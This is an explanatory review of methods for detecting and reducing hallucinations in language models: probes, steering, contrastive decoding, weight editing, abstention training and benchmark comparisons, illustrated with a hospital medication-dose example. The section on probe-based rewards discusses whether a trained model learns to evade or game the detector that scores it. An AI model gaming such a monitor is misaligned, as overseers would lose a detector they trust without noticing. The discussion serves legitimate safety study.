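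Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern. The direction that separated right from wrong answers to school science questions also helped with biology and history, but it made models worse at choosing the natural ending of a passage. It also failed when the answers changed form. Using it to choose among five free-form answers to trivia questions lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%. The paper's title has since changed to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its conclusions may now be more cautious.

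Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a task about whether one sentence implies another scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on the implication task. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones. On long answers, however, probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. A hospital that wants to monitor long answers should therefore label long answers, even though short ones are cheaper to check.

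Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model's activations contain both general directions, which separate true from false across many subjects, and narrow ones that work for only one. A probe trained on one subject may rely on a mixture of both. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than guessing (about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every one.

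That failure matters when a patient writes, "I'm sure ibuprofen is fine with apixaban, isn't it?" The hospital should include such leading questions in its training data, along with questions about different medicines and answers of different lengths.

### When to retrain a probe

A probe's weights apply to only one layer of one model, because another model's activations have different meanings even if the layer has the same width. According to *Grounding Probes*, changing the model's numeric precision, for example by compressing it to save memory, also requires a new probe. Further training can change the activations too. Ying and colleagues found that when a probe trained on other kinds of truth was tested on answers that deferred to a user, it scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

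Obeso and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because each probe stayed attached to its original model while that model processed other models' answers. The probes detected hallucinations in those answers with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on their own model's answers. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on examples not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's errors. They studied errors on facts the model could otherwise state correctly, and those facts differ from model to model, whereas an invented citation is false whichever model wrote it.

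| Change | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| New model or version, fine-tuning, or different compression | Save new activations, choose the layer again and retrain |
| New type of question, longer answers or a new prompt | Test on a labelled sample, and retrain on old and new examples if the AUROC falls |
| Hallucinations become rarer or more common | Check the share of false alarms and reset the threshold |

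An outdated probe still produces a score for every answer, so the hospital has to schedule these tests instead of waiting for an error message. Retraining is quick. For *Grounding Probes*, saving the activations from a new observer took less than an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The hospital can also reuse its labelled answers by running them through the new model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for one Mistral model on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Pharmacists would still need to label some of the new model's answers to test the retrained probe.

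## Experiments on steering, editing and training the model

A hospital that runs an open-weight model can read the model's activations, shift them while it generates text, edit some of its weights, or train it further. Which of these helps depends on why the model gave a wrong answer.

### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to use

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated wrong answers from a model that lacks the fact from wrong answers from a model that holds it. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times. They treated a model as lacking the fact if it was never right and as holding the fact if it was right all six times, and they left out everything in between. They then changed the introduction to the questions each model could answer, as in the later *HACK* experiments.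 The harshest version began with three other questions and wrong answers to them. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction.

Adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the fact, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those it made because it lacked the fact. The size of the gap is convincing, but the experiment may overstate the instruction's effect. The researchers selected errors that occurred under one particular prompt, and different prompts cause different errors, so any change of wording might have corrected some of them.

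The hospital can run the same test. If its model always answers the ibuprofen question correctly when asked neutrally, but agrees with a patient who writes "I'm sure it's fine", the model has learned the fact, and changing the prompt or the activations may get it to answer correctly. If the model is never right about a herbal remedy, it needs a source to draw on or should decline to answer.

The wrong dose in the discharge letter has a different cause. The patient's dose is in the prompt, not the weights, but the model writes the usual dose anyway. The remedy therefore has to make the model rely more on the patient's record.

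Sorting errors automatically is difficult. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts. The classifiers were 60% to 70% accurate with the harshest introduction and about 50% accurate with the others, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Adding a "truthful" direction

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models use what they know by steering a few attention heads. The method works as follows:

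1. Run questions with true and false answers through the model, and train a probe on each attention head's activations.
2. Choose the K heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each chosen head, find the direction that leads from its average activations on false answers to its average on true ones.
4. Push the head's activations in that direction at every token the model generates.

If x is the list of activations entering a layer, the attention step becomes:

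new x = x + Σₕ Qₕ (Attₕ(Pₕ x) + α σₕ θₕ)

Attₕ is the normal output of head h, and Pₕ and Qₕ convert activations to and from the form the head uses. The added term combines the direction θₕ, the standard deviation σₕ of the head's activations along that direction, and a strength α that the developer sets. The term is zero for heads outside the chosen K. The researchers used 48 heads and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B, which pushed each chosen head's activations by 15 standard deviations. Because the push is constant, a developer can store it in the model's weights, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

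They tested the method on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about misconceptions. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so it also scores whether answers are informative. The main metric is the truthful score times the informative score, so dividing it by the truthful score gives the informative share in the last column.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
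| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 97% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% | 77% |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1% | 43.5% | 89% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% |

Steering clearly made the answers more truthful, but part of the gain came from the model replying "I have no comment" more often as the steering strength α increased. Putting example answers in the prompt worked better than steering and needed no access to the model's internals. Combining the two worked slightly better still (51.4% on the main metric).

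The direction also worked to some extent on other subjects. Without new training, steering raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. In those tests the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a false one, which is easier than writing the true answer.

Later work found several side effects. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering every answer with the same strength may turn correct answers into wrong ones, and proposes steering only when a probe finds a problem. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed many others, although its method could predict many of these changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) cites studies in which steering achieved its aim but weakened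 the model's refusal of harmful requests. A hospital that steers its assistant towards truthfulness should therefore also test whether the assistant still refuses to help a patient plan an overdose.

Newer steering methods may keep answers more informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a gain of about 17% on the combined TruthfulQA score for Llama-3-8B, with more than 96% of answers still informative.

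### Contrasting late and early layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, changed how the software chooses each token and left the activations alone. They converted the activations of an earlier layer into token probabilities, as the model normally does only at its last layer. In one of their examples, "Seattle" is a likely answer about Washington's state capital at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes likely only in the later ones. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen:

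score(token) = ln q_final(token) − ln q_early(token)

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.40, while the earlier layer gives "Seattle" 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.05. The scores are ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.12 for "Seattle" and ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 2.08 for "Olympia". If these are the only candidates, the probability of "Olympia" rises from 47% to 88%.

At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise a very unlikely token could be chosen after a tiny rise in its probability.

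Chuang and colleagues reported how often the models refused and how often they were truthful, so readers can calculate each model's error rate on the questions it answered. The table counts every refusal as truthful, as the benchmark does.

| Model | False answers, all questions | Refusals | False answers, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.6% | 2.9% | 72% |
| LLaMA-7B with DoLa | 57.9% | 0.6% | 58% |
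| LLaMA-33B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 61% |
| LLaMA-33B with DoLa | 43.6% | 8.2% | 47% |
| LLaMA-33B contrasted with a smaller model | 18.5% | 62.7% | 50% |
| LLaMA-65B | 49.8% | 19.1% | 62% |
| LLaMA-65B with DoLa | 45.7% | 4.8% | 48% |

DoLa made the 33B model give more false answers, because it refused less often, but a larger share of the answers it gave were true. Contrasting the 33B model with a smaller model looks far safer in the first column, but that version refused nearly two thirds of the questions and got about half of the rest wrong. A hospital that saw only the first column would choose this version, even though it refuses most questions.

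DoLa added little delay, but it made models more likely to repeat earlier sentences, so the researchers applied a repetition penalty. DoLa also cannot supply a fact that no layer of the model contains.

These large gains came from models with little or no training as assistants. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already score 61.1% and 76.1% on TruthfulQA without any intervention. It compared 15 methods on five models, and the largest gains came from prompts that got the model to deliberate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 12.0 percentage points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA. Such a prompt is worth trying before changing the model's internals, although reasoning can make the remaining errors harder to detect.

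### Contrasting answers with and without the record

Context-aware decoding fits the error in the discharge letter better, because it strengthens the influence of a supplied document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without, and favoured tokens that the document had made more likely:

new P(token) ∝ P(token | with document) × [P(token | with document) / P(token | without document)]^α

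At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. In the earlier example, the model gave "5" a probability of 0.62 and "2" a probability of 0.31 with the patient's record in the prompt. Suppose it gives them 0.85 and 0.08 without the record. The table shows the result if these are the only two candidates.

| Strength α | "5" | "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |

The record made "2" nearly four times as likely, and the method amplifies that change until "2" becomes the most likely choice. But even at α = 1, the model would write the wrong dose in about a quarter of sampled drafts.

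Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages where the answer had been replaced with a different name, which contradicted what the model had learned. LLaMA-30B followed the passage in 9.6% of cases with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. Its scores for factual consistency in news summaries also rose, from 47.7 to 66.4 on one of the two datasets. For FLAN-T5 models, which had been trained on the original questions, accuracy on unaltered passages fell slightly, from 85.5% to 82.5% for the larger model.

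The same trade-off appears in newer models. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of previously correct answers incorrect.

Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to the comparison prompt. Removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it, so the contrast mixes two effects. They used two comparison prompts instead. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, while the other keeps the instruction but contains an unrelated passage. If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities under the two comparison prompts, the score is:

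score = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The instruction gets the higher weight because it matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree, so a strong contrast does little harm when they agree. This version gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, where it also made 3.7% of correct answers wrong. It has to process three prompts for every token. The hospital would also need to use an invented record as the unrelated passage, to avoid putting one patient's data into another patient's request.

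Amplifying a document's influence is risky when the document is misleading. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a model that correctly dated the normalisation of US relations with China to 1 January 1979 until it was given a passage mentioning a major announcement in 1978. It then answered 1978, with or without context-aware decoding. An old note of "apixaban 5 mg" in a patient's record could mislead a model in the same way, so the hospital should pass only the current prescription to the method.

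Their remedy compares the two sets of probabilities at each token. If they are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the remedy ignores the passage. Otherwise it uses the passage, and applies a contrast only if the model is still unsure, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens. On specially selected questions, the remedy beat plain context-aware decoding by 28 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But in a sample of 100 questions with misleading passages, the model was right 31% of the time with the remedy, compared with 29% when it simply read the passage and 50% without the passage.

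All these contrasts require the probabilities of many possible tokens and control over which one the software picks, so Tao and Agrawal could not run them on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Steering and decoding methods leave the model's stored facts unchanged, but Suresh and colleagues explain that knowledge editing permanently changes the weights. The best-known editing method, ROME (2022), treats one layer of the network as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W turns a "key" representing a subject into a "value" containing facts about it.

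Suppose the assistant keeps inventing an extension number for the hospital's medicines helpline, and the right number is 4100. ROME would:

1. Find the layer that matters. It scrambles the subject's name in the input, restores the original activations one layer at a time, and sees which layer brings back the original answer.
2. Record the key k that the layer receives for "medicines helpline".
3. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "4100".
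4. Change W just enough for k to produce v.

The update in the last step is:

new W = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces the
edit's effect on common keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended.

The formula also shows how an edit can affect other subjects. For a subject with key j, the layer's output shifts by (v − Wk) × (uᵀj / uᵀk). If the ratio uᵀj / uᵀk is 0.3 for "pharmacy reception", the layer's output for reception shifts by 30% of the change meant for the helpline, and the model may start giving the wrong number for reception too.

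Repeated edits add up in the same way. If 50 later edits each overlap with the helpline's key by 0.02, and all push in the same direction with similar force, their combined effect is 50 × 0.02 = 1, as large as the original edit. In practice, their effects will usually partly cancel out. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers, which limits the conflict between them.

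An edit changes an association but does not make the model infer what follows from it. *HalluEditBench* (2024), which tests edits to facts that models had actually got wrong, therefore measures more than whether the edited answer is correct. The hospital could use the benchmark's five criteria and add a sixth for repeated edits.

| Property | Test for the helpline edit |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | "What is the medicines helpline's extension?" gives 4100 |
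| Generalisation | "Is the medicines helpline on 4100?" gives yes |
| Portability | "Which extension do I call about my apixaban?" gives 4100 |
| Locality | The numbers for reception and the wards are unchanged |
| Robustness | The answer survives "Are you sure? I think it's 4200" |
| Repeated edits | All the tests still pass after the next batch of edits |

Some weight-editing methods can also make models less robust in general, according to two 2023 studies that Li and colleagues cite.

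For the helpline, one line in the prompt would work without any of these risks. A document is also easier to correct, since the hospital can replace a page when guidance changes, see which version the assistant used, and undo the change at once. Editing the weights cannot help with the apixaban dose, because the dose differs between patients and the weights are the same for everyone.

Editing makes more sense when the fact is stable and the same for all users, and the model cannot be given documents, such as a small model that runs offline on a device and has little room in its prompt. Even then, the developer has to retest the model after each batch of edits and retrain any probe that reads its activations.

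### Training for factuality and abstention

Further training can change a model's general behavior, such as how readily it guesses. Suresh and colleagues describe fine-tuning, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a way to make answers more truthful and encourage the model to abstain. They warn that it takes a lot of computation and data.

A simple form of abstention training could sort questions as Simhi and colleagues did. The developer asks the model each question several times, then trains it to give the right answer to questions it always got right and to say "I don't know" to those it never got right. The examples have to come from the model being trained, because models make different errors. When the researchers compared pairs of models on facts both held, the models' errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical.

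The resulting model can make fewer errors mainly because it answers less. Fine-tuning had some of this effect on LLaMA-7B in the TruthfulQA experiment above.

Suppose abstention training has this effect on 1,000 questions from patients:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 620 |
| Wrong | 200 | 80 |
| Declined | 0 | 300 |
| Errors, all questions | 20% | 8% |
| Errors, answered questions | 20% | 11% |

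The model now declines 300 questions, of which it would have got 120 wrong and 180 right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score falls from 800 − 200 = 600 to 620 − 80 = 540. If a wrong answer loses three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.75, the score rises from 800 − 600 = 200 to 620 − 240 = 380. A supplier that reports only the drop in wrong answers from 20% to 8% leaves out the 180 patients who lost a correct answer.

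### Using probes as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, and checking facts by web search is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes instead. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model, and built the system in stages:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is hallucinated.
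2. When the second probe raises a flag, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to that effect.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. They learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to web search.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The reward also depends on whether the text is readable and on topic.

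The researchers estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on held-out questions. Most of that did not come from the model writing better first drafts:

| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10% |
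| Corrections in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections of individual claims | 13% |
| Still present | 42% |

A hospital would therefore get the 10% if it installed the trained model without the probes, and about 31% if it added the probes and inline corrections to the original model. In its own summary, *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire acknowledges that part of the gain comes from placing corrections in the text as the model writes.

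The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve its 10% by avoiding facts. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1, so the full system was somewhat more cautious. Scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by one point or less, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The system also retracted claims more often than it corrected them. In one configuration, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved. About 15% of flags were on claims that were not hallucinated, so the model could end up retracting true claims. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down.

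Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes that the grading missed. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a hospital should still have its own pharmacists grade the output.

### Whether a model learns to evade the detector

A model trained to score well on a probe might learn to evade it. Its activations could change so that the probe classifies false claims as true, or it could learn wording that scores well without being accurate. In either case, the hospital would lose a detector and might not notice, because the scores would look good.

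Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent the first kind of evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's text. The trained model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its own activations. Misleading wording is still possible because the probes make mistakes. In one published example, a failed correction received a reward of 0.785 out of 1.

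The researchers tested whether the model had learned to evade the reward probes by running them on the trained model's own activations and using the scores to choose among 32 attempts at each correction. The share of hallucinations fixed or retracted was almost the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. Gemini's grades also improved during training, which would be unlikely if the model had learned only to score well on the probes. This is good evidence against evasion in their setup, but the comparison of activations covered a single training run, and training lasted only 360 steps. The researchers accept that evasion might appear with more training.

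In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, yet when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The model was tiny and the experiment did not test hallucination, but the result shows that a probe can be accurate on existing answers and still be unsafe to use in the reward.

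A hospital that uses a probe to train its model should keep a second detector that is not used in the reward, and have pharmacists label a fresh sample of answers at regular points during training. If the probe's scores keep rising while the pharmacists find as many errors as before, the hospital should stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.

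## Comparisons of methods across levels of access

Researchers usually test a new detector on their own choice of models, questions and labels, so their published scores don't show whether a probe would beat token probabilities or repeated sampling on the same answers. A few benchmarks compare detectors from several levels of access side by side. In the two that include activations, the detectors with the best average scores use them. But their lead in AUROC ranges from zero to more than 0.3, and they were trained on labelled answers, while the detectors they were compared with were not.

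### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, a benchmark that Li and colleagues organised by level of access, tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The tasks include trivia, reading comprehension, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its inputs. Four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote one main answer per question, plus five samples at temperature 1 for the detectors that need them. GPT-4o-mini compared each main answer with reference answers and labelled it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

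The table shows AUROC averaged over all the datasets.

| Model | Black-box average | Grey-box average | White-box average | Best black-box | Best grey-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.627 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

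The averages are close because white-box detectors vary so much. On Llama-3.2-3B they range from 0.567 for CCS, which looks for a consistent direction in pairs of contrasting statements, to 0.755 for MIND, a small neural network that reads the last layer. The best white-box detector beat the best grey-box one by 0.04 to 0.07. That comparison slightly favours the white-box group because it had the most entries and so the most chances of a high score.

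Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. A white-box detector performed best on all seven, by margins of less than 0.001 to 0.13. Stated confidence, the weakest black-box signal on both smaller Llama models, improved with model size. Its average AUROC on those seven datasets was 0.61 for the 3B model, 0.68 for the 8B and 0.71 for the 70B. A hospital that rents a much larger model should therefore test stated confidence before ruling it out.

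### The advantage of labelled answers

The four strongest white-box detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM and SEP, were trained on 60% of each dataset, with correctness labels, and tested on another 20%. SEP, the semantic entropy probe, normally learns without these labels, but this version used them. None of the black-box or grey-box detectors were trained, and the benchmark leaves out trained grey-box detectors such as LOS-Net, so its results can't separate the value of using activations from the value of training on labels.

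Some of the results suggest that correctness labels matter a great deal. EigenScore and CCS use activations but don't train on these labels, and both scored below perplexity on all four models. But labels were not enough by themselves, because ICR Probe, a trained detector, also scored below perplexity on all four.

A smaller test that Li and colleagues ran to measure cost gave a similar result. It used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. With the full training data for the same datasets and model, SAPLMA's was 0.72 and perplexity's was 0.67. Perplexity needs no training, so its change of 0.10 shows how unreliable a test on about 20 examples can be, but SAPLMA's AUROC changed in the opposite direction.

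Small test sets are a problem elsewhere in the benchmark too. The Llama-3.2-3B results on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, are based on 33 answers, and MIND's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.45 to 0.87. Li and colleagues also used the test data to decide which end of each detector's scale meant "hallucinated", so no published score is below 0.5. A hospital has to decide this in advance, and a weak detector may then do worse than guessing.

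### What the scores mean for a discharge letter

On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool use, but no detector scored above 0.68 on summarisation. The best summarisation scores for the other three models were between 0.66 and 0.70. A detector of this kind could therefore be much more useful for an assistant that books follow-up appointments through the hospital's software than for one that drafts letters.

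Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters contain a hallucination, and the detector's scores for letters with and without hallucinations follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.68 would have to flag about 540 of the 950 correct letters to catch 40 of the 50 with hallucinations. With an AUROC of 0.93, it would flag about 100. At 0.68, a pharmacist checking the flagged letters would read more than half of all letters, which is not much better than reading them all.

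The summarisation figures come from XSum, where models summarise a news article in one sentence, so they are only a rough guide to a letter several pages long. GPT-4o-mini's labels may also have lowered the scores, because a good summary can differ from the reference summary. RAGTruth, where models write from supplied material, may be a closer match. The best scores on RAGTruth ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, all from white-box detectors, while perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.74.

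By default, Li and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in an answer. In a long letter, this could hide a single wrong dose, just as averaging token probabilities does. The hospital would probably do better with a probe that scores each token separately.

### A medical benchmark with images

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for reading activations. It tested nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images, using 4,392 questions about 366 images of the digestive tract. GREEN, a clinical scoring model, compared each answer with an expert-verified answer, and any score below 1 counted as a hallucination. ReXTrust was the only detector that read activations.

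| Model | Hallucinated answers | ReXTrust, AUROC | Best other detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.93 | 0.59 (highest token entropy) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3% | 0.90 | 0.76 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 0.80 | 0.56 (mean token entropy) |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.1% | 0.90 | 0.81 (lowest token probability) |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.91 | 0.75 (highest token entropy) |

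The average gap was 0.195. ReXTrust was also the only detector trained on labelled answers, up to 2,400 for each model, from the same collection of images. Each image came with 12 structured questions, so ReXTrust may partly have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. These results show what a hospital might gain from combining activations with a few thousand labels on a narrow, unchanging task.

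RadFlag, a black-box detector for medical image models, had AUROCs of 0.37 to 0.55. Under OpenHalDet's rule for choosing the direction of a score, the 0.37 would have become 0.63. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49, even with ten samples per question.

Lawal and colleagues describe errors that a model repeats with confidence. When shown an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples, though a more lenient labeller might have called this imprecise rather than wrong. Errors with at least 80% agreement between samples made up 20.4% of Lingshu's hallucinations and 8.9% of those across all five models.

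Such errors can explain only part of semantic entropy's failure. If it had ranked that 8.9% of errors below every correct answer, and the other errors as well as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' tests (AUROC 0.79), its overall AUROC would have been 0.911 × 0.79 ≈ 0.72, not 0.49. The models' correct answers must also have varied a lot, which might happen when a model is unsure and guesses right.

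### Combining several scores

A developer who has several signals can combine them. Bouchard and Chauhan tested their weighted average of signals, which they call an ensemble, on four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and six sets of questions. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than any of its components in 18 of the 24 pairings of model and question set. The best method in each pairing had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.93.

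Among the individual scores, agreement between samples came first in 11 of the 24 combinations, a judge model in eight and token probabilities in five. Token probabilities were available in only 18 combinations, because the version of GPT-3.5 used didn't return them. The judges did better than in an earlier version of the study, which used only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 combinations and the most accurate at answering the questions. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so a judge would probably rank higher today.

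Filtering answers by agreement between samples didn't help when the samples hardly varied. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its original answer in 99% to 100% of samples, and the answers left after filtering were no more accurate. Filtering helped a lot on questions about obscure subjects, where Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 15% of the time overall but 69% of the time on answers with a confidence above 0.6. Because filtering withholds answers, a hospital should also count how many patients would still receive one.

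Bouchard and Chauhan's judges had only the question and the answer, but a developer can add other scores to the ensemble, including one from a check against a source. Suppose every draft of the letter says that a patient's kidney function is back to normal, so agreement is 1.0, but a judge with access to the patient's record gives the claim 0.1. If agreement has a weight of 0.3 and the judge's score has a weight of 0.7, the confidence is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim would go to a pharmacist.

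### How labels can change the ranking

All these comparisons depend on labels that a program or a model produced. One common program, ROUGE-L, measures overlap in wording. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. It then divides the length of that series by the number of words in the answer (precision) and in the reference (recall), and combines the two:

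ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as correct if its score is above a cut-off. Valjakka and colleagues note that published tests of detectors have used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5. The table applies both cut-offs to three answers about the apixaban dose, with "2.5 mg twice daily" as the reference answer.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
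| 5 mg twice daily | 0.75 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| According to the record, the prescribed dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg twice daily | 0.44 | Correct | Hallucinated | Right |
| One 2.5 mg tablet in the morning and one at night | 0.27 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Right |

The only wrong answer gets the highest score, and the longer answers lose points for their extra words. A detector that only counted words would match these labels well. This may help explain why answer length could match complex detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). The same paper reports that every method performed far worse when the labels came from a judge model, which the researchers had checked against human labels, instead of from word overlap.

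Judge models make mistakes too. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges and several automatic measures with human labels on 900 answers, and all of them agreed with the human annotator much less than a second person did. Random mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Here *a* is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are actually correct, and *b* is the share labelled correct that are actually hallucinated. If both are 10%, a perfect detector scores only 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.70. The detectors stay in the same order, but systematic mistakes, such as a bias against long answers, can change it. Valjakka and colleagues found that many automatic labels are strongly biased in one direction.

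Artificial errors can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that many benchmarks ask a language model to write false answers, and that these answers carry traces of the instruction. HaluEval contains such answers, and a probe in *The Confidence Manifold* reached an AUROC of 0.99 on it after retraining. In OpenHalDet, the models wrote their own answers to HaluEval questions, and the best detectors reached 0.80 to 0.87. These lower scores are consistent with Marín's point, though the two studies used different models and probes.

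To avoid these traces, Marín had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, 40 of them medical, and matched the length of each invented answer to a correct one. The invented answers may therefore share that person's habits.

Marín studied detectors that need only text embeddings. One version measures the shift from a question's embedding to its answer's and compares it with the average shift in verified question-answer pairs. A score near 1 means the answer moves away from the question in the usual direction. The method can catch an answer with off-topic vocabulary, such as protein-folding terms in an explanation of gene editing. It can't be expected to tell Sydney from Canberra as the capital of Australia, or to separate the two apixaban doses, because embeddings reflect how words are used, not whether a sentence is true.

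The average shift transferred between subjects when the invented answers departed clearly from the topic, but not when it came from answers that a language model had written on instruction or from a mixture that included errors in ordinary wording. A hospital that buys an embedding-based detector should test it on letters from its own assistant, even if the detector scored well on a public benchmark.

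### Cost per 100 answers

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with one data-centre graphics processor.

| Detector | Access | Extra generations per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 1 (about 3 tokens) | 10.9 |
| MIND | White-box | 0 | 84.3 |
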